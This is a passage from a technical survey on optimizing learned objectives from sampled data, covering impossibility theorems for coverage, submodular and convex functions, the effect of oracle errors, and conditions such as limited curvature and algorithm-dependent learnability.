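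In the proof, $\ell$ is $\log\log n$, which grows very slowly but without limit, so the chance of an informative sample falls below any fixed power of $1/n$. The value of a bad group also grows with $\ell$, and the paper bounds it by $\ell^{O(\ell^4)}$. This is negligible next to $n^{1/5}$ for large enough $n$, but even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, $n$ must have more than 100,000 digits. The bound is probably much looser than necessary, but with it, the theorem's rates shouldn't be used to estimate the loss in a real problem. Small cases like the ones above are a better guide to what can happen at ordinary sizes.

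### Masking elements

Larger samples create another problem for the proof. In the original example with ten groups, a random set of a million elements contains about 10 from each group. It almost always includes at least one element of every bad group, so its value is 9 plus the number of good elements in it. An optimizer that knows the groups could subtract 9 from the value and check which group has that many elements in the set. A few samples would usually be enough to identify the good group.

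Even without knowing the groups, the optimizer could compare the average value of the sets that contain a given element with the average for those that don't. The difference is about 1 for a good element and almost 0 for any other. Several thousand samples would be enough to identify the good elements.

To prevent this, Balkanski and colleagues replace the worthless elements with masking elements. They divide every item into $n^{3/5}$ equal pieces and number the pieces. Each masking element gets a random number and covers the piece with that number in every item. Let $q(S)$ be the share of piece numbers that the masking elements in $S$ cover, and let $W$ be the total weight of all items. Then

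$$f(S)=\big(1-q(S)\big)\big[\text{value of the good and bad elements in }S\big]+q(S)\,W .$$

When $q(S)=1$, the masking elements cover everything, and the value is $W$ whichever group is good.

In the example, $W$ is 109 and each item has about 16,000 pieces. A hundred masking elements have a combined value of less than 0.7, under 1 percent of the total weight, so they are no use to an optimizer that can pick only 100 elements. But a random set of a million elements almost certainly covers every piece, in which case its value is exactly 109 and gives no information about the groups.

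Samples of intermediate size are still a problem in the example. A random set of 16,000 elements leaves about 37 percent of the pieces uncovered and contains two or more good elements about 1 percent of the time. An optimizer that is given the groups could probably identify the good one from a few hundred samples of this size. Masking therefore has to be complete before samples are large enough to contain more than $\ell$ elements of any one group.

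The sizes in the proof ensure this. There are slightly fewer than $n^{1/5}$ groups, each with slightly fewer than $n^{2/5}$ elements, and all the remaining elements are masking elements. A sample of fewer than about $n^{3/5}$ elements contains less than one element of each group on average, so it is very unlikely to contain more than $\ell$ elements from any given group. In larger samples, the masking elements almost certainly cover every piece.

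### Why no distribution helps

The proof has to work for every distribution, so it fixes $D$ first and then assigns the elements to groups at random. Any particular set will almost certainly have the same value whichever group is good. This holds for every set that $D$ might produce, so at least one assignment makes nearly all samples from $D$ uninformative, and the proof uses that assignment.

In the example, better-chosen samples wouldn't help. If someone picks any 1,000 sets of 100 elements and then forms the groups at random, the chance that at least one set contains two elements of the same group is only about 0.5 percent.

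The same reasoning applies to an optimizer that chooses polynomially many sets in advance and requests all their values at once. A value oracle is more powerful because each query can depend on earlier answers. Balkanski and colleagues note that polynomially many such adaptive queries are enough to exactly recover a coverage function with polynomially many items.

The last step averages over which group is good. The optimizer may know all the groups, but its data are the same in every case, so its choice $S$ can't depend on which group is good. If there are $r$ groups, then on average at most $k/r$ of its $k$ elements are good. Their value is close to $1/r$ of the value of the whole good group, because the value of good elements is nearly proportional to their number. Let $\gamma$ be how many times more valuable the good group is than any $k$ bad elements or any $k$ masking elements. Then

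$$\mathbb{E}[f(S)]\ \le\ \left(\frac{1+o(1)}{r}+\frac{2}{\gamma}\right) f(\text{good group}),$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that goes to zero as $n$ grows. Since this is an average over the possible good groups, at least one of them leaves the optimizer with no more than this fraction. Both $r$ and $\gamma$ are close to $n^{1/5}$, which gives the first bound. The 19 in the example comes from the same calculation, with 10 from the good group and 9 from the bad ones.

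The second bound is weaker because its construction uses fewer items. The functions $C_p$ need a separate item for every subset of a group, so the number of items grows exponentially with group size. But the good and bad groups have to agree only on sets of up to $\ell$ elements, so a smaller collection of items works if every such set covers the right total weight. Balkanski and colleagues construct one with about $k^\ell$ items, using polynomials modulo a prime number. To keep this number polynomial in $n$, they shrink the groups to $2^{\sqrt{\log n}}$ elements. This makes the good group less valuable relative to the bad ones, so the optimizer loses less.

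### Functions and data that escape the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result. For every distribution, there is some coverage function on which the optimizer fails, but the proof constructs these functions so that the samples don't reveal their best sets. The theorem doesn't show that typical coverage functions have this property, let alone typical reward models.

Some classes of functions avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a set is worth only as much as its best element. If the samples are random sets of size $k$, about $n\log n$ of them will almost certainly include the best element, so the highest-valued sample is optimal, even though the samples may not determine the function everywhere. Additive functions, where each element contributes a fixed amount, are also easy to optimize from suitable samples. Submodular functions with limited curvature, where an element always keeps at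 least a fixed share of its value whatever else is in the set, are an intermediate case. *The Power of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2016) shows that a constant approximation ratio is possible for them. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves that convexity is not enough to make a function optimizable from samples.

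More informative samples can also help. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, suppose that each sample lists the items it covers as well as their number. In the example with ten groups, two samples that each contain one element of the same bad group would then show the same item, while two that each contain one good element would show different items. An optimizer that knows the groups could almost certainly identify the good one from 10,000 samples, because about ten of them would contain a good element. If the samples gave only values, the chance that any of the 10,000 contained two good elements would still be about 0.5 percent.

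Their algorithm estimates what each element covers by taking the items covered by every sample that contains the element. This estimate can wrongly include items that nearly all samples cover. The algorithm therefore returns, with equal probability, either the best set according to its estimates or the first sample, which probably covers the wrongly included items. On average, this achieves half the best possible value with unlimited computation, or about 32 percent in polynomial time.

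The guarantee requires that samples contain at most $k$ elements, that every element appear in them reasonably often, and that the presence of one element not make others more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that dropping any one of these conditions makes a constant ratio impossible. For example, if the samples are much larger than $k$, every one of them may cover all the items, which would make the lists useless.

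The lists work because all items count equally in this model. If the items have unknown weights, knowing what each element covers is not enough, and the theorem of Balkanski and colleagues still applies. In the example, every group could have both 100 separate items and one shared item. The good group's separate items would have weight 1 and its shared item weight 0, while the bad groups' separate items would have weight 0 and their shared items weight 1. The optimizer could then have every list in advance and still be unable to identify the good group.

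Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to give the optimizer an easier task. *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions* (Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues, 2018) gives it a fresh batch of sets from $D$, without their values, and requires it to pick one that is nearly the best in the batch. A PMAC learner can do this because, with enough training data, its predictions are probably accurate on every set in the batch. The set with the highest prediction is then within the learner's accuracy factor of the best.

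Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove the converse: an algorithm that can pick near-best sets from such batches can be used to predict values, by comparing a new set with sets whose values are known. So under this standard, a class of functions is optimizable essentially whenever it is learnable.

However, the best set in a batch can be much worse than the best set overall. In the example with ten groups, the best of 1,000 random sets is usually worth 1, while the good group is worth 100.

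## Convex and submodular minimization, and errors in every value

Coverage functions are hard to maximize exactly, even with a value oracle. But with one, an optimizer can find the exact minimum of a submodular function in polynomial time and get arbitrarily close to the minimum of a convex function. From samples alone, both minimization problems can become practically impossible, even for PAC-learnable functions.

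In this section $f$ is a cost, so lower values are better. The lowest possible cost may be zero, which would make ratios useless. The results are therefore stated in terms of regret, which here is the cost of the chosen input minus the lowest possible cost, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Submodular minimization from samples

An optimizer can achieve an average regret of at most 1/2 without looking at any data. Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (2017), describe an algorithm that returns either the empty set or the set $N$ of all elements, each with probability one half. To see why this works, let $S^*$ be the cheapest set and consider adding all the elements outside it. By diminishing returns, this adds at least as much to the cost of the empty set as to the cost of $S^*$:

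$$f(N\setminus S^*)-f(\emptyset)\ \ge\ f(N)-f(S^*).$$

So $f(\emptyset)+f(N)\le f(S^*)+f(N\setminus S^*)\le f(S^*)+1$, and the average of the two costs is at most $f(S^*)+\tfrac12$.

Their main theorem is that data barely improve on this. For some PAC-learnable class of submodular functions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below $1/2-o(1)$ from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they come from.

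For example, suppose the samples are uniformly random sets, which include each element with probability one half. There are 10,000 elements, of which 100 are good, and the optimizer isn't told which. The objective to be minimized equals $0.5+|S|/20{,}000$ on any set $S$ that lacks at least one good element. On a set that contains all 100, it drops to the number of other elements divided by 20,000, so the set of only the good elements has value 0. A random set contains all 100 about once in $10^{30}$ draws, so in practice every sample will fit the formula $0.5+|S|/20{,}000$.

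An optimizer that uses this formula picks the empty set, which isn't the best set, but the formula correctly predicts its value of 0.5. Other submodular functions fit the samples equally well, and some of them predict too low a value for the set the optimizer picks. In another of the paper's examples, half of all the elements are good, and the learned function treats the other half as good instead. It agrees with the true function on almost every random set, but the set that minimizes it has a predicted value of 0 and a true value of 0.75, which is worse than the empty set's.

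### Hiding the good elements from every distribution

Better-chosen samples would solve the example with 10,000 elements. A set that leaves out just one element has an objective value of about 1 if that element is good and about 0.5 if it isn't. Sampling all 10,000 such sets would identify every good element.

To rule out all distributions, Balkanski and Singer add masking elements, as in the proof for coverage functions, but with a different cost function. With 100 million elements, their construction has 50 million good elements, 10,000 bad ones, and just under 50 million masking elements. The costs are as follows, apart from a shift of 0.005 that keeps them between 0 and 1:

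- A set with at least one masking element costs 1, minus one hundred-millionth for each good or bad element in it.
- A set without masking elements costs 0.5, plus 1/20,000 for each bad element and for each of the first 100 good elements. Every further good element lowers the cost by one hundred-millionth.

The set of all good elements has an objective value close to zero. But a sample can help distinguish good elements from bad ones only if it contains more than 100 good elements and no masking elements. For any fixed set of more than 100 elements, if the elements are then assigned to groups at random, the chance that the set contains no masking elements is below one in $10^{30}$. In general, the number of samples needed is at least $e^{\Omega(n^{1/4})}$.

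An algorithm may well be able to identify the masking elements from the samples. That doesn't help much, because the 10,000 bad elements together add 0.5 to the objective, about as much as the 50 million good ones subtract. A set that mixes the two in their natural proportions therefore has a value of about 0.5, the same as the empty set.

Balkanski and Singer give a polynomial-time learner for predicting these costs, whereas the learner for coverage functions had to try every possible sketch. The new learner treats an element as a masking element if a linear formula exactly fits all the samples that contain it. It then separates the remaining samples into those with few good elements and those with many, and uses linear regression on the second group. To bring the average absolute error below $\epsilon$, it needs roughly $n^3+n^2/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the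 training samples never distinguish good elements from bad ones, new samples from the same distribution will rarely do so either, so the learner can predict their costs without knowing which elements are good.

A problem's difficulty with a value oracle is a poor predictor of its difficulty from samples. Finding the maximum of a nonnegative submodular function, with no limit on the size of the set, is NP-hard. Yet Balkanski and Singer point out that a uniformly random set, which can be chosen without any data, achieves at least a quarter of the maximum on average.

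### Convex minimization from samples

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an optimizer that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

For convex functions, Balkanski and Singer prove that any nontrivial guarantee can still require a number of samples exponential in the number of variables $n$. Their result holds for a PAC-learnable class in which, as Qian and colleagues report, the number of samples needed for learning grows only about linearly with $n$. For functions on the cube $[0,1]^n$ with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can beat a regret of $1/2-o(1)$, again. Choosing the center of the cube achieves regret of at most 1/2 without data. The center lies halfway between the best point $x^*$ and its mirror image, where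 the function is at most 1, so by convexity the value at the center is at most $\tfrac12 f(x^*)+\tfrac12$.

The functions in the proof depend on a hidden partition of the variables. Polynomially many samples are enough to predict a function's value at almost every point, but they don't reveal the part of the partition that determines the minimum.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Divide 1,000 variables at random into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and let

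$$h(x)=\frac12+\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i\in A}x_i-\sum_{i\in B}x_i\Big),\qquad f(x)=\max\Big\{h(x),\ \frac{3}{4n}\sum_{i}|2x_i-1|\Big\}.$$

Both functions inside the maximum are convex, so $f$ is too. Suppose the samples are random corners of the cube, where every variable is 0 or 1. The second function equals 0.75 at every corner. The first is larger only if $A$ contains far more ones than $B$, which has a probability below $10^{-50}$. So $f$ is almost certainly 0.75 at every sample, and the constant prediction 0.75 is almost always exactly right. The true minimum is 0.3, with the variables in $A$ at 0.3 and those in $B$ at 0.7. An optimizer with no information about which variables are in $A$ can't do better than 0.5 on average, which is the value of $f$ at the center of the cube.

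The slope of $f$ near the samples wouldn't help either. Close to a typical corner, $f$ equals the second function, which slopes down towards the center whatever the halves are. Nearer the center, $f$ equals $h$, and raising one variable slightly increases $f$ if the variable is in $A$ and decreases it if the variable is in $B$, so 1,000 queries there would identify both halves. A sampling distribution that included enough points near the center would also reveal the halves, so a theorem about all distributions needs a more complicated construction.

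Limiting steepness rules out sudden drops like the one in the submodular example, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the convex case. In the convex example, moving one variable across its whole range already changes the function's value by at most 0.001. Balkanski and Singer also prove strong lower bounds for Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is limited, and for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola.

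They also show that polynomially many samples are enough for some classes of functions and distributions. A simple case is a function known to be quadratic. With 100 variables, it has 5,151 coefficients, so 5,151 exact samples will usually determine the whole function, including its minimum.

### When every value is slightly wrong

Suppose the optimizer can evaluate, at any point, a learned objective $\hat f$ that is within $\eta$ of the true cost everywhere. By the naive argument, an exact minimizer of $\hat f$ has regret at most $2\eta$, but the optimizer still has to find one.

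This assumption is strong, because a model with accurate parameters can still give very inaccurate values. In an example from the first version of the paper by Balkanski and colleagues, one person starts a chain of a million people who always pass a message on, and another person reaches 200 people directly. If the model estimates that each link in the chain works 99 percent of the time, it predicts that a message will reach only about 100 people along the chain, so the optimizer picks the person who reaches 200.

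Even when all the values are accurate, the search can be hopeless. Singer and Vondrák, in *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* (2015), take the function $h$ from the example above as the true cost. It is linear, and its minimum is 0, with the variables in $A$ at 0 and those in $B$ at 1. They then flatten it:

$$\hat f(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{if } |h(x)-\tfrac12|\le\eta,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

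The error never exceeds $\eta$, and $\hat f$ has the same minimum as $h$. But if the optimizer doesn't know the halves, the two sums in $h$ nearly cancel at almost any point it tries, and $\hat f$ equals 1/2 there. Each query has at most a $2e^{-\eta^2n/6}$ chance of returning a different value. With a million variables and $\eta=0.05$, the optimizer would need more than $10^{90}$ queries to have a realistic chance of learning anything about the halves. Until then, it will almost certainly return a point whose true value is at least 0.45.

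Singer and Vondrák's theorem covers errors as small as $n^{-1/2+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$. With errors of this size, any algorithm needs a number of queries that grows like $e^{n^{\delta}}$ to get the regret below $1/2-o(1)$.

The search fails because flattening destroys convexity. If a convex function is flat around a point, that point is a minimum. But $\hat f$ is flat around the center of the cube and falls only much further away, so gradient descent from the center never moves. Balkanski and Singer flatten a set function in the same way. Their learned function can be made arbitrarily close to a submodular function on every set, but it isn't submodular and is intractable to minimize.

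Errors do less damage when they have helpful structure. If $\hat f$ is convex, the optimizer can minimize it directly. If the errors are independent random noise, averaging the values at many nearby points usually removes most of it. Singer and Vondrák don't assume independent noise, partly because fitting a model to data can introduce a bias that doesn't average out.

They also study errors that are a fixed percentage of the true value. These are harmless for a linear function with no constant term, because $n$ queries give every coefficient to within the same percentage. If the function has a large constant term, even a small percentage error can hide all the coefficients. For some convex functions with linear constraints on the variables, no algorithm can then guarantee a value within any finite multiple of the minimum without exponentially many queries.

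These theorems are about the number of queries an optimizer makes, so they don't apply to one that can read the formula for $\hat f$. In the flattened example, the formula would reveal the halves immediately.

### How small the errors have to be

The flattened example also suggests that search becomes feasible once $\eta$ is below about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.0005 with a million variables. At a random corner of the cube, $h$ typically differs from 1/2 by about that much, so with a smaller $\eta$ many random queries fall outside the flat region and return exact values of $h$. Enough of these values determine all the coefficients of $h$.

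For convex functions in general, *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) describes two earlier results. Belloni and colleagues showed that polynomially many queries are enough to reach a regret of $\epsilon$ if the errors are at most of order $\epsilon/n$. Li and Risteski then found a threshold that holds up to logarithmic factors:

$$\max\left\{\frac{\epsilon^2}{\sqrt n\,MR},\ \frac{\epsilon}{n}\right\},$$

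where $M$ limits the steepness of the function and $R$ measures the size of the region. With a million variables, $MR=1$ and a target regret of 0.1, the threshold is 0.00001, so the errors must be about 10,000 times smaller than the regret the optimizer is aiming for. Below a constant fraction of the threshold, a polynomial-time method works on regions such as a ball. The matching hardness result starts well above it, though. The logarithmic factor is in the tens of thousands for a million variables, which leaves a wide range of errors where neither result applies.

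The optimizer needs such accurate values because it uses them to work out which way is downhill. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) estimates the slope in each direction by comparing the values at two points. If the points are about $r$ apart, an error of $\eta$ in the values causes an error of about $\eta/r$ in the slope. A larger $r$ reduces this error, but the slope may change between the two points, so the method has to choose an $r$ that balances the two problems.

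Submodular maximization has a similar threshold. As the first section noted, errors above $1/\sqrt n$ can make search infeasible, while errors below $1/k$ allow a constant approximation ratio. The greedy algorithm compares sets that differ in one element. One of $k$ elements may add only about $1/k$ of the total value, so an error larger than that can hide the difference. The table applies a bound by Qian and colleagues to a monotone submodular function with $k=100$.

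| Largest error in any value | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 58% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 4% |

Approximate submodularity can also be defined by gains instead of values. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ is the smallest ratio of the total that elements add separately to what they add together. It is 1 for a submodular function. For a pair of gloves it is 0, because one glove is worthless without the other. The greedy algorithm guarantees $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value, which is 39 percent for $\gamma=0.5$. A function can be close to a submodular function in value and still have a low $\gamma$. If each element adds less than 1 percent, errors of 1 percent can erase all those gains and reduce $\gamma$ to 0.

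### Missing information and hard search

Unlimited computing time would solve the flattened example, but not the submodular example with the halves swapped. In the submodular example, even a complete search finds the misleading set, and only different data could show that its predicted objective value is wrong.

The two failures also look different to the optimizer. If every value is accurate to within $\eta$, the true cost of the point it returns is within $\eta$ of the predicted cost, so a failed search shows up as a high predicted cost. When information is missing, the predicted cost can look optimal even though the true cost is high.

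Requiring the learned objective to be convex or submodular makes it easy to minimize but doesn't supply the information missing from the samples. The function with the halves swapped is submodular, so an optimizer can find its misleading minimum in polynomial time.

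## Where a learned objective has to be accurate

A learned objective that is accurate on every input can replace the true one, but polynomially many samples are seldom enough to learn an objective that accurate. Less accuracy is enough if the true function has a simple structure, if the data include more than the function's values, or if the optimizer only has to match the best of a limited set of options. An optimizer also needs accuracy only at the inputs it evaluates, but those are hard to predict.

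### Accuracy everywhere

Here $f$ is again a value to maximize. Balkanski and colleagues call a function recoverable if a learner can use polynomially many samples to produce, with high probability, an $\hat f$ such that for every set $S$

$$\Big(1-\frac1{n^2}\Big)f(S)\ \le\ \hat f(S)\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac1{n^2}\Big)f(S).$$

With 1,000 elements, every prediction must be accurate to within one part in a million. If a monotone submodular function is recoverable, running the greedy algorithm on the learned function $\hat f$ achieves at least $1-1/e-o(1)$ of the best value, essentially the same guarantee as with a value oracle.

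The permitted error shrinks as $n$ grows because the greedy algorithm makes $k$ choices, and each can lose a little value. If every prediction is within a fraction $\beta$ of the truth, the proven guarantee is the usual one times $\big(\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\big)^k$, which is about $1-2k\beta$ when $k\beta$ is small. An error of a fixed percentage is too large, since Hassidim and Singer's worst-case errors can then keep the ratio near $1/\sqrt n$. But requiring an error of at most $1/n^2$ is stricter than necessary. With $n=1{,}000$ and $k=100$, an error of that size lowers the guarantee by 0.02 percent, and one 100 times larger would lower it by only 2 percent.

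Some simple functions are recoverable. If a function depends on only five of the elements, there are 32 combinations of those five, and enough random samples will include them all. Additive functions are recoverable if the samples include each element independently and no element's value is negligible compared with the largest. Coverage functions are not recoverable in general. If they were, the greedy algorithm would achieve a constant ratio, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

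Recoverability is sufficient but not necessary for optimizing from samples. Balkanski and colleagues show this with unit-demand functions, where a set is worth as much as its best element. Suppose one element has an unknown value between 0 and 1, and 999 others are each worth 1. Any set that contains one of the others is worth 1, so the unknown value can be learned only from the set that contains that element alone. If the samples are random sets of 100 elements, that set never appears and no learner can predict its value, but the highest-valued sample is still optimal.

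Maximizing a learned objective $\hat f$ could still fail here, because the optimizer would choose the unknown element if $\hat f$ gave it a value of 5. Returning the best sample is safe because its true value is known.

### Functions with limited curvature

The curvature $c$ of a monotone submodular function measures how much of its value an element can lose when other elements are already in the set:

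$$c=1-\min_{S,\,e\notin S}\frac{f(S\cup\{e\})-f(S)}{f(\{e\})}.$$

Additive functions have $c=0$. If $c=0.5$, every element always adds at least half of what it is worth alone. In the example with ten groups, $c=1$, because a second element from a bad group adds nothing.

When $c$ is below 1, an element that adds a lot to random sets must also add something to any other set, so the optimizer can rely on average contributions, which it can estimate from random samples. In *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski and colleagues draw samples uniformly from all sets of at most $k$ elements. They estimate each element's average marginal contribution, meaning how much it adds on average to a random set of $k-1$ other elements. The estimate is the average value of the samples of size $k$ that contain the element minus the average value of the samples of size $k-1$ that don't.

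The algorithm collects the $k$ elements with the highest estimates into a set $S$. It returns $S$ if a lower bound on the value of $S$ exceeds the average value of a random set, and otherwise returns a random set.

To see what this guarantees, let $x$ be the average value of a random set as a fraction of the best value. If the elements of the best set add little to random sets, the random sets must already be valuable. More precisely, the average contributions of those elements sum to at least $1-cx$ times the best value. The elements of $S$ have contributions at least as high, and by the definition of curvature they keep at least $1-c$ of them when combined. So $S$ achieves a ratio of at least $(1-c)(1-cx)$, while a random set achieves $x$. The worst case is when the two are equal, which gives

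$$\frac{1-c}{1+c-c^2}.$$

This ratio is tight, apart from a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. A simpler analysis in the earlier paper gave $(1-c)^2$, which is 25 percent for $c=0.5$ and 1 percent for $c=0.9$. The table compares the tight ratio with $1-c/e$, the best possible guarantee with a value oracle.

| Curvature | From samples | With a value oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 82% |
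| 0.9 | 9% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 63% |

The proof that no algorithm can do better uses a function with a few good elements, many more bad ones, and a far larger group of poor ones. For $c=0.5$, a poor element is worth 0.4. A good element is worth 1 alone but adds only 0.8 to a set full of poor ones. A bad element also adds 0.8 at first, but once a set contains more than a few bad elements, each further one adds only 0.4. Samples consist mostly of poor elements, so good and bad elements both seem to add 0.8. The optimizer can't tell the two apart, and because bad elements far outnumber good ones, nearly all the elements it picks are bad. Its set is worth about $0.4k$, no more than a random set, while $k$ good elements are worth $k$.

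The algorithm has to be given $c$, and Balkanski and colleagues prove that $c$ can't be learned from samples. In many applications $c$ is 1. For example, if all of one person's followers also follow other people, adding that person to a campaign that already includes those others reaches no one new.

Average contributions are still somewhat useful when $c=1$. The algorithm that achieves roughly $n^{-1/4}$ for all monotone submodular functions sorts elements into bins by their average contributions, then returns either the best sample of size $k$ or a random selection from a random bin. With 10,000 elements, $n^{-1/4}$ is 10 percent, but the guarantee is lower by logarithmic factors, partly because the proof relies on randomly picking the right bin out of about 28.

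### Samples that list the covered items

For coverage functions, lists of covered items can make up for unlimited curvature. The algorithm by Chen and colleagues returns either the first sample $T_1$ or the set $T_2$ that it chooses from its estimates. Those estimates can be much too high but never too low, and $T_1$ almost certainly covers all the wrongly included items, so

$$f(T_1)+f(T_2)\ \ge\ \hat f(T_2)\ \ge\ \alpha\max_{|T|\le k}f(T),$$

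where $\alpha$ is the approximation ratio of the method that maximizes $\hat f$. Choosing between the two at random therefore achieves $\alpha/2$ on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than half of the best value for some distributions that meet their conditions. If the samples are uniformly random sets of exactly $k$ elements, a different algorithm gets arbitrarily close to $\alpha$, which is 63 percent in polynomial time. This requires $k$ to be between $(\ln n)^2$ and $n/2$, and the number of items not to be extremely large.

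With 1,000 elements, 500 items and samples that each include 10 percent of the elements, the proof of the $\alpha/2$ guarantee requires about 7 million samples for a 95 percent probability of success. Qian and colleagues point out that real data often contain only the values, which is a more basic limitation.

### Choosing from a fresh batch

As noted earlier, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that an optimizer can compete with the best of $m$ fresh samples exactly when the class of functions is PMAC learnable. The proof that learning is enough takes a single line. Let $\hat S$ be the set in the batch with the highest prediction and $S^\circ$ the set with the highest true value. If $\hat f(S)\le f(S)\le\alpha\hat f(S)$ for every set in the batch, then

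$$f(\hat S)\ \ge\ \hat f(\hat S)\ \ge\ \hat f(S^\circ)\ \ge\ \tfrac1\alpha f(S^\circ).$$

This is the naive argument from the first section, with error measured as a factor instead of a difference. It works here because both sets come from $D$, where the learner's guarantee applies.

The predictions have to be accurate on all $m$ sets at once. If each prediction fails with probability $\epsilon'$, they all succeed with probability $(1-\epsilon')^m$. To keep the overall failure rate at $\epsilon$, the learner needs

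$$\epsilon'=1-(1-\epsilon)^{1/m}.$$

For a batch size of $m=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the permitted failure rate is about 5 in 100,000. For a batch of a million, it is about 5 in 100 million. As the batch grows, the task approaches optimization over all inputs, and the permitted rate approaches zero.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that in the worst case a learner can't tolerate a higher failure rate. Suppose there are about 19,500 equally likely sets, and one is worth much more than the rest. A batch of 1,000 samples contains the valuable set about 5 percent of the time, and an optimizer that didn't see it in training can't identify it. To be 95 percent sure of having seen it, the optimizer needs about 58,000 training samples, three times the number of possible sets. It succeeds here only by memorizing the answer. Learning can reduce the number of samples needed only if the values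 of some sets carry information about the values of others.

When the optimizer can't create its own options, it is natural to test a learned objective on how well it compares the options in a fresh batch. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied how a platform could choose which Twitter hashtag to promote from those already in use. The aim was to pick the hashtag that would eventually spread to the most people. Their data covered 4,155 hashtags, each described by its first 5 to 15 active users. They trained a coverage function to score the best hashtags in a batch above the others, rather than to predict how many users each would reach. Its choices spread further than those of four alternatives, including linear regression, and they improved as the batch grew, while those of most alternatives did not. Part of the advantage may be that the model used the retweet network, which let it count the people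 the early users were likely to reach.

Best-of-N also chooses from a fresh batch of responses, but its regret bounds are usually relative to a better policy rather than the best response in the batch.

### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

An optimizer that searches the whole space may still evaluate only a tiny part of it. To choose 100 elements out of 1,000, the greedy algorithm evaluates 95,050 sets, while there are about $6\times10^{139}$ sets of size 100. Qian and colleagues therefore propose algorithm-dependent learnability, which requires accuracy only at the inputs that a particular algorithm $\mathcal A$ visits. For every $f$ in the class, a learner with polynomially many samples must produce an $\hat f$ such that, with high probability,

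$$(1-\beta)f(x)\le\hat f(x)\le(1+\beta)f(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ that } \mathcal A \text{ visits when it runs on } \hat f .$$

An algorithm visits an input when it evaluates that input, even if it then rejects it. The greedy algorithm visits every set it could form by adding one element to its current set.

For monotone submodular functions, this is enough to make the greedy algorithm work. With $\rho=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$, the set $S_k$ that it returns satisfies

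$$f(S_k)\ \ge\ \frac{\rho/k}{1-\rho(1-1/k)}\Big(1-\rho^k\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\Big)\max_{|T|\le k}f(T).$$

The ratios in the previous section's table come from applying this bound with an error limit on every set, but they also hold if the limit applies only along the path.

The proof follows the algorithm one step at a time. Let $S_i$ be its set after $i$ steps and $S^*$ the best set. By submodularity, some element of $S^*$ would close at least $1/k$ of the gap between $f(S_i)$ and $f(S^*)$. The algorithm evaluates the set with that element added. It may prefer another set, but only one with at least as high a predicted value. Both predictions are within $\beta$ of the truth, so the chosen set is worth at least $\rho$ times as much as the other:

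$$f(S_{i+1})\ \ge\ \rho\Big[\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)f(S_i)+\frac1k f(S^*)\Big].$$

Applying this $k$ times gives the theorem.

The learned objective can be completely wrong about $S^*$, which the algorithm may never visit. The proof also needs less accuracy than the definition requires. It needs only that $\hat f$ does not overestimate the $k$ sets the algorithm adopts and does not underestimate the sets that add an element of $S^*$. Overestimating a set does no harm if the algorithm still rejects it.

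Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for local search on submodular functions that need not be monotone, with no limit on set size. The algorithm adds or removes one element at a time while this raises the predicted value enough, then returns either the final set or its complement. With exact values it achieves about one third of the maximum, and with errors of $\beta$ the guarantee falls to roughly $1/(3+4n\beta)$. A random set achieves a quarter of the maximum on average without any data, so the guarantee improves on it only if $\beta$ is below about $1/(4n)$. For 1,000 elements, the errors must be below about 0.025 percent at every set on the search path.

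### Gradients along the path

Gradient descent moves according to slopes, so Qian and colleagues state the condition for gradients instead of values. Let $f$ now be a convex cost. Its gradient has length at most $G$, and no two points in the region are more than $R$ apart. If the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f$ differ by at most $\zeta$ at each of the $T$ points where the algorithm uses a gradient, the average of those points has regret of at most

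$$\frac{(G+\zeta)R}{\sqrt T}+\zeta R .$$

With $G=R=1$, $\zeta=0.05$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 0.06. More steps shrink the first term, but the 0.05 from gradient error remains. The proof relies on $f$ being convex, which ensures that moving against the true gradient makes progress towards the minimum. An error of $\zeta$ in the gradient reduces that progress by at most $\zeta R$. The learned objective doesn't have to be convex.

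Its values don't have to be accurate either. Adding a million to every prediction leaves the gradients and the path unchanged. Accurate values also don't guarantee accurate gradients. Singer and Vondrák's flattened function is within $\eta$ of the true cost everywhere, but its gradient at the center of the cube is zero, while the true gradient has length $1/\sqrt n$. The farthest corners of the cube are $\sqrt n$ apart, so $\zeta R=1$, which is the whole range of the cost, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

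### Why the path is hard to check

The path depends on the learned objective, so nobody can know it before fitting $\hat f$. In general, this makes it impossible to collect training data along the path in advance, and accuracy on random inputs is weak evidence of accuracy along the path.

In the example with ten groups, a learned objective $\hat f$ that treats a bad group as the good one is almost never wrong on random samples. But once the greedy algorithm has chosen one element of that group, $\hat f$ predicts that a second will add 1, when the true gain is zero. Because the algorithm chooses elements by their predicted gain, these errors lead it to the sets where $\hat f$ is wrong.

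If the errors on the greedy path were always below some fixed multiple of $1/k$, the greedy algorithm would achieve a constant ratio. The impossibility theorem rules this out for coverage functions learned from polynomially many samples, whatever the distribution, so no learner can guarantee such small errors on the path in that setting. Algorithm-dependent learnability narrows down where accuracy has to hold but doesn't provide a way to obtain it.

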